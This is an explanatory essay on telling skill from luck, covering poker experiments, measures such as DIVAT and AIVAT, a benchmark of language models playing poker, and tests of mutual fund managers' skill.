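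| True gap | Players in each group | Ordinary random deal | Fixed cards remove half of the variance | Fixed cards remove three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 bb/100 | 75 | 22% | 38% | 65% |
| 21 bb/100 | 150 | 38% | 65% | 91% |
| 11 bb/100 | 75 | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| 11 bb/100 | 150 | 14% | 23% | 41% |

The experiment could therefore have had a good chance of detecting a gap as large as that between the top and bottom 1% only if fixing the cards removed most of the luck. It would probably have missed the more plausible gap of 11 bb/100 in every case. The true power is somewhat lower, because the calculation treats the players' results as independent, although one player's gain is another's loss.

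The fixed-limit tables were probably a better test. If the standard deviation there was about 3 big blinds per hand, as in Fiedler's survey, a comparison with 75 players per group would detect a gap of 11 bb/100 about 41% of the time, even with a random deal. The experts didn't finish significantly ahead at these tables either, which is modest evidence against a large gap.

Fixing the cards doesn't remove all the luck of the deal, because an expert and an average player at the same table can't hold identical cards in the same hand. If the experts always had the same seats, any advantage in those seats' cards would appear at all 50 tables, and adding tables would not average it out. Switching the two groups' seats at half of the tables would balance the advantage between them.

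### Why the result doesn't rule out skill

A non-significant difference can mean that there is no gap or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. Suppose the two groups had finished exactly level. With 150 players in each and an ordinary random deal, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap (roughly, the values compatible with the data) would run from −25 to +25 bb/100. If fixing the cards halved the variance, the interval would still run from about −18 to +18. Both intervals easily include an advantage of 10 bb/100, which would be very valuable to a regular player.

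Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that 60 hands is a small sample, but suggested that differences in skill might shrink with longer play. Hard-Boiled Poker calls this a misunderstanding of the game. Players may well learn from each other, but the effect of luck also shrinks quickly as they play more hands. The standard error of a win rate over 6,000 hands is a tenth of what it is over 60, so the gap in skill would have to shrink by more than 90% for the longer experiment to be less sensitive.

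Ritter Meduna von Riedburg (2018), in *Die subjektive Wahrnehmung des Pokerspiels*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Meyer, reports a similar result for 300 people who all played no-limit hold'em. They too played 60 hands with a fixed deck, in groups of three experts and three average players, and again the experts did not finish with significantly more money. This second result adds only limited evidence, because if each experiment had a 38% chance of detecting a real gap, both would miss it 38% of the time, even with completely separate samples. The experts were also more confident of success, which is to be expected if they were classed as experts partly because they described themselves as successful.

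The design's main strength is that it avoids many of the problems with online records, because players couldn't look for weak opponents, leave after a loss or move to other stakes. It also resembles how many people play, in short sessions against strangers. Over so few hands, skill makes little visible difference in the online data either, even between the top and bottom 1% of players. The experiment is consistent with luck playing a large role in one short session, but it provides very little evidence about a year of play.

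### Teaching some players a strategy

DeDonno and Detterman (2008) trained their own players, so they didn't need to find experts. They taught some students a strategy based on expert advice and others no strategy, then had both groups play hundreds of hands of Texas hold'em. According to Hannum and Cabot, in *Toward Legalization of Poker*, the instructed students did better, and DeDonno and Detterman called it an "unequivocal finding" that poker is a game of skill.

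This is stronger evidence that skill exists than a comparison based on self-ratings, because the researchers created the difference in knowledge. If they assign people to the two groups at random, talent and confidence should be about equal in both. But a beginner can improve quickly just by folding more weak hands, so the size of the effect applies to beginners. We can't tell from it how much skill matters between two players who both know the basics, or whether skill affects results more than the cards do.

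Another way to identify good players is to use their past success. Palomäki and colleagues describe a 2011 laboratory experiment in which players with significant tournament success won more in a simulated poker task than intermediate players and novices did. They also describe two online studies that scored decisions instead of winnings and found that more experienced players made more mathematically sound choices. Scoring decisions removes the luck of the cards, but it works only for problems with a known best answer, and it doesn't show how much money a good decision is worth.

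### Simulating skilled and unskilled players

Hannum and Cabot used a computer to simulate a billion hands of two-player fixed-limit hold'em, far more than any student could play. One player chose at random among the permitted actions. The second, whom they call skilled, raised whenever possible and otherwise called. The second player won about 97% of the hands and an average of $6.44 per hand. Hannum and Cabot describe the result as strong evidence that skill predominates.

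They give the $6.44 as 1.6 big blinds, but this appears to be a mistake. In the $2/$4 game they simulated, $4 is the bet size in the later rounds, while the big blind is normally $2. Working through every possible sequence of bets gives $6.44 only if the big blind is $2. The player therefore won about 3.2 big blinds per hand, or 322 bb/100, which is more than 15 times the gap between the top and bottom 1% of online players.

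The "skilled" player raises every time without looking at the cards. This strategy wins because the random player folds at some point in 94% of hands, often after raising several times. It would quickly lose money against anyone who waited for good cards. The simulation proves that some ways of playing poker are much worse than others, so poker isn't a game of pure chance. It doesn't show what share of the result comes from skill when both players are trying to win.

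The same paper includes more realistic simulations of ten-player tables, each running for a million hands at stakes of $20/$40, with betting profiles from commercial poker software. When all ten players had the same skilled profile, their results ranged from a loss of $3.96 an hour to a win of $3.49, so luck had little effect over that many hands. With five skilled and five unskilled players, the skilled ones won an average of $565 an hour and the unskilled ones lost as much. At 30 hands an hour and a big blind of $20, that is a gap of about 188 bb/100, nine times the gap between the top and bottom 1% of real online players.

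The result depends heavily on how the "unskilled" profile plays. A single unskilled player at a hold'em table with nine skilled ones lost $1,165 an hour, or about 29 of the larger bets. In seven-card stud, another form of poker, a single unskilled player against seven skilled ones lost $28 an hour at stakes of $6/$12, or a little over two of the larger bets. Measured in bets, the hold'em loss was about 12 times as large, probably because the hold'em profile played much worse and not because hold'em involves 12 times as much skill. Highly skilled players also won convincingly in earlier simulations by Cabot and Hannum (2005), and the same caution applies there.

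### Comparing three kinds of player

The Dutch economists Borm and van der Genugten proposed a measure of skill that makes the choice of weak player explicit and includes the effect of chance. Dreef explains and refines it in *Skill and Strategy in Games* (2005). The measure is based on the Dutch Gaming Act, under which organisers need a licence to offer games for money unless the players usually have the main influence on their chances of winning.

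The measure compares the expected results of three players. A beginner has just learned the rules and plays a simple strategy. An optimal player uses the best strategy available to someone who can't see the hidden cards. A "fictive" player knows in advance how the cards will fall but can't change them. The difference between the first two is the learning effect, and the difference between the last two is the random effect, which measures how much the optimal player loses by not knowing the cards. The formula is

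skill level = learning effect / (learning effect + random effect)

The measure is 0 for a game in which learning doesn't help and 1 for a game in which knowing the chance events in advance wouldn't help a good player.

In a small example game, the player draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 5, and the dealer draws one from a second, identical set. After looking only at their own card, the player either passes or bets one unit that it is higher than the dealer's. Equal cards cancel the bet.

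With a 5, the player wins four times in five and ties the other time, so a bet is worth 0.8 units on average. A bet is worth 0.4 with a 4 and nothing with a 3, and it loses 0.4 with a 2 and 0.8 with a 1. Averaging over the five cards gives these results.

| Player | When they bet | Average result per round |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Always | 0 |
| Optimal player | With a 4 or 5 | 0.24 |
| Fictive player | Whenever their card is higher than the dealer's | 0.40 |

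The learning effect is 0.24 and the random effect is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, so the skill level is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%.

The number of rounds doesn't affect the relative measure, because it compares only expected results, which all grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the three players would expect to win 0, 240 and 400 units, which gives the same 60%. Nobody therefore has to decide how many rounds count as "the game". The CRF, by contrast, is itself a number of rounds, about five for the optimal player here.

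Beginners are hard to define, and a small change in the definition can move a game across the 50% line. If beginners in the card game already know to pass with a 1, they win 0.16 units per round. The learning effect then falls to 0.08 and the skill level to 33%, although the rules and the best strategy are the same.

Dreef says researchers can decide how beginners play by assuming random choices, watching real beginners or asking a gambling expert. Random choices may be reasonable for roulette, but even a poker beginner can think of something better, so the random player in Hannum and Cabot's simulation would be a poor model of one. Watching people is expensive and works only for games that are already offered. Borm and van der Genugten considered using the average player but rejected the idea because people would rarely agree on how that player behaves.

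The fictive player is also harder to define when several people play. In poker, opponents may vary their play unpredictably, for example by bluffing at random. A fictive player who knows the cards and what the opponents are about to do will win more than one who knows only the cards, which makes the random effect larger and the skill level lower. Borm and van der Genugten used the version that knows only the cards, while Dreef describes both.

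Carroll defines skill very differently in Preposterous Universe, calling a game with chance a game of skill only if some strategies work better than others and the best one is unknown. Blackjack fails this test because its best strategy is known. Under the relative measure, the difference between a beginner and someone who has learned that strategy still counts as skill. According to Hannum and Cabot, Borm and van der Genugten found more skill in hold'em, seven-card stud and draw poker than in blackjack, roulette or the dice game craps. Such a ranking doesn't settle whether poker is legally a game of skill, and Dreef leaves judges to decide how high the skill level must be.

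## Removing luck from the score

The Bremen experiment fixed the cards in advance, but an expert and an average player at the same table still held different cards in any one hand. Duplicate play removes the effect of that difference on the score. In duplicate bridge, the same deals go from table to table, and each pair is scored against other pairs who held the same cards. In duplicate poker, two programs can play a series of hands, have their memories erased, swap seats and play the same cards again.

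Kan (2007), in *Postgame Analysis of Poker Decisions*, gives an example from two-player fixed-limit hold'em. Alice has the better cards, makes a full house and wins 11 big blinds from Bob. When they swap seats and replay the same cards, Bob wins only 6. Alice finishes the two hands 5 big blinds ahead, although each player held the better cards once.

Suppose X is one player's result in a particular seat, and Y is the other player's result in the same seat with the same cards. If both have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference is

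σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ² × (1 − r)

With separate deals, r is zero and the variance is 2σ². Using the same cards therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − r and, by the repetition formula, the number of hands needed by the same factor.

Kan tested this with two programs that played 400,000 deals in both seatings. A single hand had a standard deviation of 4.75 big blinds. Averaging two hands with different cards would reduce that to 3.36, but averaging two hands with the same cards reduced it to 1.64. The variance with the same cards was therefore 24% of the variance with different cards, which implies a correlation of about 0.76.

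The remaining 24% arises because the players treat the same cards differently. If one folds early and the other stays in and hits a lucky last card, the swap doesn't cancel that luck. A set of deals may also happen to suit one player's strengths.

People are harder to test this way because they remember hands. According to Kan, experienced players can notice a repeated hand even after several thousand others. Human teams can instead put two team-mates in opposite seats at separate tables, but then any difference between the team-mates affects the result.

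### Subtracting the luck of a card

An analyst can adjust a score for luck without replaying the contest. The analyst estimates what a player's situation is worth before and after each chance event, then subtracts the change from the player's result.

A hand from Ethier (2024), in *Variance reduction in Texas hold'em and in video poker*, shows how this works. One player has the tens of spades and clubs, and the other has two red kings. The shared cards so far are the king, queen and jack of spades and the seven of diamonds. Both players have bet everything, and one card is still to come. The player with the tens is behind but will win with any ace, any nine or most of the other spades, which makes 14 of the 44 unseen cards. (Ethier counts 15, but the seven of spades would give the other player a full house.)

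If each player has put in 100 big blinds, the pot is 200. The tens are worth 14/44 of it, or 63.6 big blinds, so their holder's expected result is 63.6 − 100 = −36.4 big blinds.

| Last card | Probability | Actual result | Luck of the last card | Luck-adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for the tens | 14/44 | +100 | +136.4 | −36.4 |
| Loses for the tens | 30/44 | −100 | −63.6 | −36.4 |

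The luck column has a probability-weighted average of zero, so the adjustment is unbiased: subtracting luck doesn't change the player's expected result. It also removes all of the last card's random variation, which has a standard deviation of 93 big blinds.

Nobody knows exactly what a situation is worth while betting is still possible, but the adjustment stays unbiased even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose an analyst values the tens at +80 after a winning card and −60 after a losing one. Weighted by probability, these values average −15.5, so a winning card counts as 95.5 of good luck and a losing card as 44.5 of bad luck. Removing that luck from the actual results of +100 and −100 gives +4.5 and −55.5, which still average −36.4. The bad estimates leave some noise in the score but don't shift its average.

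This works only if the value before the card is the average of the values after it, weighted by the true probabilities. The analyst must also choose the estimates without looking at the results.

Players can remove some of this luck themselves by dealing the remaining cards more than once, with each deal deciding an equal share of the pot. Ethier shows that n deals leave the expected result unchanged and cut the variance to slightly less than 1/n of its original value, because a card used in one deal can't appear in the next. In the hand above, two deals would lower the standard deviation from 93 to 65 big blinds, and four would lower it to 45. Dealing all 44 cards would reduce it to zero and give exactly the luck-adjusted result.

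Luck can still strongly affect the result over four deals. In a televised hand with a pot of $199,600, the professional Phil Hellmuth had an 86% chance of winning, suggested four deals and lost three of them. Ethier cites Malmuth's objection that cardrooms shouldn't allow multiple deals because weaker players would win less often in the short term and might stop coming.

### Splitting a hand by equity

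The statistician Rick Schoenberg applies a similar idea to whole hands in a textbook excerpt published in *Luck vs. skill in poker*. A player's equity is the size of the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it if nobody bets again. Schoenberg counts equity gained from the deal as luck and equity gained during the betting as skill.

The excerpt covers 27 televised hands over which Howard Lederer beat Dario Minieri. In one hand, Minieri won 4,300 chips, of which the method attributes 2,005 to luck and 2,295 to skill. Over all 27 hands, it attributes 82% of Lederer's gain to luck. Minieri's total skill score was −13,478 chips, but two failed bluffs alone lowered it by 40,117. Without those two hands, Minieri would have had the higher skill score, so the total is very weak evidence about who plays better.

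Schoenberg also points out that the method can count what most people would call bad luck as a lack of skill. If one player gets two aces and the other two kings, the player with the kings will naturally bet a lot while far behind, and the method will lower that player's skill score. Kan makes the same criticism of an older tool that scored each decision as if the players could see each other's cards. It penalised players for calling with the second-best possible flush when the opponent had the best one.

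Good folds are also a problem, because a fold can never score above zero by this method. Suppose the pot is 100 and a player has a 20% chance of winning, so the player's equity is 20. The opponent then bets 100. Calling would cost the player 100 for a 20% share of a 300 pot, which is worth 60, so the net value of calling is −40. Folding is better, but it gives up the equity of 20 and so gets a skill score of −20.

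These objections matter most for single decisions and short matches. Over a long record, both players get the aces about equally often and the luck part averages close to zero, so the average skill score approaches the player's true edge. Guo, Khuu and colleagues defend the method in *Distinguishing luck from skill through statistical simulation*, using 3,000-hand matches between simple programmed strategies. The correlation between luck and skill scores was between −0.09 and 0.14 in nine of their 12 main comparisons, but 0.37 to 0.46 in the other three, all of which involved a weak, cautious strategy. A player who continues only with good cards tends to be credited with skill right after a lucky deal, so the skill scores in those three comparisons probably still contained a lot of luck.

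### DIVAT: comparing decisions with a baseline

Equity doesn't account for future bets. DIVAT, a tool that Darse Billings invented and Kan helped to develop at the University of Alberta, does. It was made for two-player fixed-limit hold'em and uses both players' private cards, the shared cards and the record of bets, but doesn't require either player's strategy.

DIVAT compares the players' decisions with a simple baseline strategy that bets strong hands and never bluffs. The baseline ranks each hand from 0 to 1 by how it compares with the hands an opponent might hold. On the last round, it folds hands ranked below

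bet / (pot + bet)

With a pot of 50 and a bet of 10, it would fold the weakest 17% of hands. Before the last card, a hand needs a rank of at least 0.58 to be worth one bet and 0.825 to be worth two.

The program values a situation by playing both hands to the end with the baseline strategy for every possible set of remaining cards and averaging the results. The score for each betting round is the value after the players' actual bets minus the value after the baseline's bets. The program adds up the scores for the four rounds.

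In the hand where Alice won 11 big blinds, Alice's score is −0.9. Alice hid a strong hand by checking (declining to bet), so less money went into the pot than the baseline would have put there. After the swap, Alice lost 6 big blinds but scores +5.1, because Bob won less than the baseline would have with the strong cards and Alice made a good fold at the end. The two scores add up to 4.2, close to the 5 big blinds that Alice won overall. (Kan used plain equity to value the situations in this example, because it is easier to check by hand.)

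Kan also tested DIVAT on a match where neither side could have an edge. One program always called and the other always raised, so every hand went to the end with the same size pot. After 100,000 hands, the caller was ahead by 2.6 bb/100, but the DIVAT score was only 0.09.

The next table uses the match between two programs that tested duplicate play. The last column applies the earlier formula for a test at the 5% level with 80% power and counts both halves of a duplicate match.

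| Method | Share of the original variance left | Hands needed to detect an edge of 5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 100% | 71,000 |
| Duplicate play | 24% | 17,000 |
| DIVAT | 17% | 12,000 |
| Duplicate play and DIVAT | 12% | 8,700 |

The choice of baseline made little difference. Kan changed the rank needed for a first bet from 0.58 to values between 0.46 and 0.70, and also varied the folding rule, one betting round at a time. Over 100,000 hands, the estimated edge stayed between 10.5 and 11.1 bb/100.

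Missing cards are a more serious problem, because poker players don't normally show a hand they have folded. An analyst could use DIVAT only for the hands where both players' cards are known, but how people play affects which hands those are, and Kan accepts that this version may be biased. Even the full version had a small bias, because the tables of values for the first betting round used a slightly different way of ranking hands.

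### AIVAT: removing the luck of a program's own choices

A player who bluffs at random may happen to do so when the opponent is strong, and DIVAT doesn't remove that kind of luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that does, if at least one player is a program whose probabilities for each action are known.

AIVAT first replaces the result of the hand with an average over all the private cards the program could have held, weighting each possibility by how likely the program was to bet as it did with those cards. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever cards it held. AIVAT then subtracts the estimated luck of the cards, as in the all-in example. It also treats the program's random choices as chance events and subtracts their estimated luck.

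In two-player no-limit hold'em, this method lowered the standard deviation per hand from 13.0 to 4.0 big blinds, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for the luck of the cards, would have saved just a third of the hands.

AIVAT removes more luck when its estimated values fit the players better. In a tiny version of poker with almost perfect estimates, it cut the standard deviation of the scores by over 99%. When one player instead called or raised at random, the same estimates cut it by only 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategy the researchers used. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also links better value estimates to lower variance.

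A bad enough value estimate can make the corrected score noisier than the chip count. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, found this with 10,000 hands played by the program Pluribus. They didn't have the program's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards. When they used value estimates learned from a small sample, the standard error of Pluribus's win rate rose from 8.8 to 9.9 big blinds per 100 hands.

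Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates lowered the standard error to 7.5. Kim and Sandholm report that the weighted score needs 43% fewer hands than their unweighted score for the same precision. Compared with simply counting chips, it needs about 27% fewer. The weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results.

They also fitted the value estimates to the same hands they were evaluating. When they chose the estimates that made the variance as small as possible, all 14 players had win rates above 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player was a winner, and also that each was a loser. The score is guaranteed to be unbiased with any estimates, but only if they are fixed before anyone sees the data.

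### Programs against professionals

These methods became important once poker programs started to play strong humans, who can't play hundreds of thousands of hands. In 2003, the professional Gautam Rao played about 7,000 hands of fixed-limit hold'em against an early University of Alberta program. Rao finished ahead by 4.8 bb/100. Kan's later DIVAT analysis puts his lead at 1.1 bb/100, with a standard error of about 2.5, so it was still unclear who was better.

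In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against the program Claudico over seven days. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

The program DeepStack produced a much clearer result in late 2016, when it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*). It won 49.2 bb/100 in chips, just over four standard errors from zero. The AIVAT estimate of its win rate was 48.6 bb/100, more than 20 standard errors from zero.

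AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which gives the same precision as playing about 44 times as many hands. This made it possible to judge results against individual opponents. Over 3,000 hands, the standard error would have been up to about 48 bb/100 for the chip count, but was roughly 7 for the adjusted score. DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh lost by 7 bb/100, which could easily have been luck.

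The overall win rate exaggerates DeepStack's edge over the players who finished their matches. It averaged 39.4 bb/100 against those 11, which implies that it won about 74 bb/100 from the 22 who stopped early. Those 22 would have lost 75 bb/100 by folding every hand. AIVAT removes luck from the score, but it can't correct for who enters a match or how seriously they play.

In January 2017, the program Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Kim and Sandholm use this match to show how much time and money such tests take. It lasted 20 days, with play from morning to evening, and had a $200,000 prize pool.

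Pluribus later played 10,000 hands at six-player tables against five professionals at a time. It lost 7.0 bb/100 in chips, with a standard error of 8.8. The AIVAT estimate, made with full knowledge of the program's strategy, was a win of 4.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.5. Getting the same precision from chip counts would have taken about 124,000 hands.

Kim and Sandholm say AIVAT showed that Pluribus was superhuman. The adjusted result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which passes a one-sided test at the 5% level but narrowly fails the two-sided test used for the earlier thresholds. This is good evidence that Pluribus had an edge over these opponents, but the edge could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10 bb/100.

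### Language models at the poker table

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used AIVAT to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program made by the researchers' company. The table shows the results, in bb/100, for the six best models in March 2026.

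| Model | Chips won or lost | Luck-adjusted win rate | Standard error of the adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

Two of the models finished ahead in chips, but both clearly lost after the adjustment. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the cards the program could have held lowers the result from +29.1 to +5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's lucky choices gives −17.8. If single hands varied as much as in the DeepStack match, the chip counts would have standard errors of up to about 37 bb/100, so ranking the models by chips would be almost meaningless. The model with the best adjusted score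 came sixth in chips.

The adjusted scores are precise enough to show that all the models lose to the program and that the best ones are far ahead of the older GPT-4, which lost 136 bb/100. They aren't precise enough to rank the top five, because first and fifth place are 6.2 bb/100 apart and the standard error of that difference is about 6.0. The top model leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by nearly four standard errors, so that difference is very probably real.

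The error margins in the main results table of Provost and colleagues are one standard error for the GPT-5 models and about two for everything else. This makes the GPT-5 results look about twice as precise as they should in comparison.

If the 1.8 bb/100 gap between the top two models is real, detecting it with 80% power would take about 280,000 adjusted hands from each. The 5,000 hands cost $1,041 for GPT-5.3 and $1,915 for GPT-5.4, so the longer test would cost roughly $165,000 at the same prices.

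More hands against the same program wouldn't show which of two models would win if they played each other. Kan notes that poker results are often circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't take advantage of a model that plays very predictably. An opponent that did adapt might produce a different ranking.

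## Finding skill among many records

Luck-adjusted scores need chance events with known probabilities, such as the deal of a card. The stock market doesn't provide these, so anyone judging investors has to work with their actual results, often thousands of records at once. The best records will look impressive even if no investor is skilled.

Suppose 10,000 people with no skill each make ten even bets. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten, so about ten people should do it. If an observer picked one person beforehand and that person won all ten, luck would be a poor explanation. But a few perfect records among all 10,000 people are no evidence of skill, because luck alone would produce at least one more than 99.99% of the time.

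Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 do have an edge and win 70% of their bets. On average, 2.8 of them will win all ten, and so will 9.7 of the other 9,900. More than three-quarters of the perfect records still belong to people with no skill.

### How good the luckiest record looks

The table shows how the best result grows with the size of the group when nobody has any skill. Results are in standard errors above zero and are assumed to be independent and normally distributed. The third column gives the threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole group at about 5%. It comes from a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of people tested. The last column shows how many hands a poker player with an edge of 5 bb/100 needs for an 80% chance of passing that threshold.

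| People tested | Best result expected from luck | Corrected threshold | Hands needed from each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 227,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.81 | 385,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.48 | 540,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.06 | 693,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.56 | 845,000 |

The best result produced by luck alone grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. Testing 10,000 players therefore takes only 3.7 times as many hands from each player as testing one. That is still a large increase for an investor, whose record grows by one year at a time.

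With fresh data, a much smaller correction can be enough. In the betting example, the dozen or so people with perfect records could make ten more bets, and an observer could keep those who win at least eight. About 38% of the skilled people and 5% of the others would pass, leaving on average 1.1 skilled people and 0.5 lucky ones. The share of lucky people falls from 77% to about a third. However, about 97 of the 100 skilled people never reach the second round because they lost at least one of their first ten bets.

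### Fund managers

An actively managed mutual fund pools many people's money and pays a manager to choose what to buy. Researchers usually measure the manager's edge as alpha, the fund's average return minus that of a passive portfolio with similar holdings. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) estimate that the true alphas of US stock funds have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year before expenses.

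In any one year, luck affects a fund's return much more than an alpha of 1.25% does. If luck typically moves the yearly return by 5 percentage points relative to the benchmark, a test needs about 126 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting that alpha. If the researcher tests 1,000 funds and corrects for the number of tests, it needs about 380 years.

Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) ranked US stock funds each January by their return in the previous year and followed them for the next 12 months. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year. But 4.6 of those points came from the kinds of stocks the funds held, especially stocks that had recently risen and kept rising for a while. Fees and trading costs accounted for another 1.7. Most of the remaining persistence came from the worst funds continuing to do badly.

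A 2009 draft of Fama and French's study found that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992, according to the abstract reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor.

Fama and French argue that such tests are weak because a ranking based on a short period is mostly noise. With the figures assumed above, one year's results have a reliability of only about 6%. Even if every manager's skill never changed, last year's top tenth would beat the average fund by only about half a percentage point this year. Finding little persistence is therefore poor evidence that all managers are equally good.

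#### Shrinking each record

An analyst can move every fund's record toward the group average according to its reliability, as Tango did with baseball teams, instead of testing funds one by one. Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, reports Bradford Cornell's estimate that about 92% of the variation in fund performance is random noise, so the reliability is about 8%. Suppose the average fund trails its benchmark by 1 point a year after fees, and one fund beats the benchmark by 9 points. That fund is 10 points above average, and the analyst keeps 8% of the difference, or 0.8 points. The best estimate of the fund's true alpha is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2%, so it would be expected to trail its benchmark slightly.

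If the analyst has the right figures for the average and the spread of true skill, the estimate needs no further correction when the fund is the best of thousands, because the calculation already allows for how often luck produces such a result. However, the simple formula assumes that skill follows a normal distribution. If nearly all managers have no edge and a handful have a large one, the formula overestimates the skill of lucky managers with no edge and underestimates the skill of the few who have one.

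#### Counting the false discoveries

A Bonferroni correction is too strict for an investor who wants a portfolio of good funds and can tolerate a few duds. That investor cares more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky funds among those that pass a test. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) developed a way to estimate this rate for funds.

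A fund is skilled if its true alpha is positive after costs, unskilled if it is negative, and zero-alpha if the manager picks stocks just well enough to cover the costs. We can estimate the share of zero-alpha funds from each fund's p-value, which is the probability that a zero-alpha fund would get a result at least as far from zero as that fund did. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of clearly good and clearly bad funds cluster near 0. Almost all the high p-values therefore come from zero-alpha funds. If 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6, where 40% of the zero-alpha funds should be, then about 75% of all funds (30/40) have zero alpha.

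Barras and colleagues give an example in which 75% of funds have zero alpha, 23% are unskilled and 2% are skilled. In a test at the 10% level, a fund looks skilled if its estimated alpha is more than 1.65 standard errors above zero. About 5% of the zero-alpha funds pass this threshold by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds, and 91% of the skilled funds pass, which is 1.8% of all funds. Two-thirds of the funds that look skilled are therefore lucky. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce the lucky share of passing funds to about 9%, but half of the skilled funds would fail.

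They applied the method to 2,076 US stock funds that existed at some time between 1975 and 2006.

| Returns measured | Unskilled | Zero-alpha | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all costs | 24.0% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| Before fund expenses, after trading costs | 4.5% | 85.9% | 9.6% |

The estimated share of skilled funds, 0.6%, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It had been 14.4% in early 1990. When Barras and colleagues treated each five-year period of a fund's life as a separate record, they classed 2.4% of the records as skilled, so a few managers may do well for a while.

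They also used the method to choose funds at the start of each year from 1980 to 2006, limiting the choice to higher-ranked funds when they estimated that more of the apparent winners were lucky. These portfolios had an alpha of 1.45% a year, higher than that from buying the top tenth of funds. This is stronger evidence of skill than the classification because the returns came after the funds were selected.

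The method has trouble detecting moderate skill. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found in simulations that it misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as zero-alpha. In the illustration by Barras and colleagues, skilled funds have an alpha of 3.8% and average three standard errors above zero, so one standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. An alpha of 2% is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so many such funds have unremarkable p-values and look like zero-alpha funds. The estimate that 75.4% of funds have zero alpha is therefore probably too high, and some of those funds have true alphas above or below zero.

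#### A simulated world without skill

Fama and French compared the whole spread of fund results with what luck alone would produce. They estimated each fund's alpha from monthly returns between January 1984 and September 2006. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's returns, which kept the ups and downs but made the true alpha zero. They built new histories for all the funds by drawing months at random from these adjusted returns, and repeated this 10,000 times. If some managers are skilled, the best real funds should do better than the best funds in a typical simulation.

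Few funds seemed good enough to earn back what they charged. Before expenses, Fama and French found more very good and very bad results than luck would produce, and they based the standard deviation of 1.25 points on this excess. It implies that about 16% of funds have true alphas above 1.25% a year and only 2.3% have alphas above 2.5%. The simulations suggest that the true standard deviation is between 0.75 and 1.75 points. This range is fairly narrow, even though alpha is hard to measure in a single fund, because the estimate uses more than a thousand funds at once.

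The method can therefore show that skill exists without identifying who has it. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* explains that lucky bad managers end up at the top along with the good ones. Fama and French expect low-cost index funds, which track the market, to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) used similar simulations and found more skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried to reconcile the two results and concluded that both tests were flawed. The Fama and French test can miss funds with large alphas because it draws months at random, so a fund with a short history may get very few of them. These tiny samples produce extreme scores that hide real skill, a problem Harvey and Liu call undersampling. The Kosowski test finds skill too often even when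 every alpha is zero.

### Why able managers can have ordinary returns

A skilled manager can still have a poor return after costs. Before costs, active investors as a group earn the market return, so one can beat the market only if another falls behind. Fees then make the average active investor trail the market, much as the rake makes the average poker player lose money. The two rows of the table above show that most managers who can beat the market before expenses earn their investors no more than the market return after them.

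Good returns also attract money, which makes them harder to repeat. Buying an underpriced share pushes up its price, and a bigger fund has to make bigger purchases. Suppose a manager can find $10 million a year of extra profit, however large the fund is, and charges a 1% fee. With $200 million to invest, the fund beats its benchmark by 5% before the fee and 4% after it. Investors then add money until the fund reaches $1 billion. The $10 million is now 1% of the fund, just enough to cover the fee, so the fund's alpha has fallen to zero even though the manager is as skilled as before.

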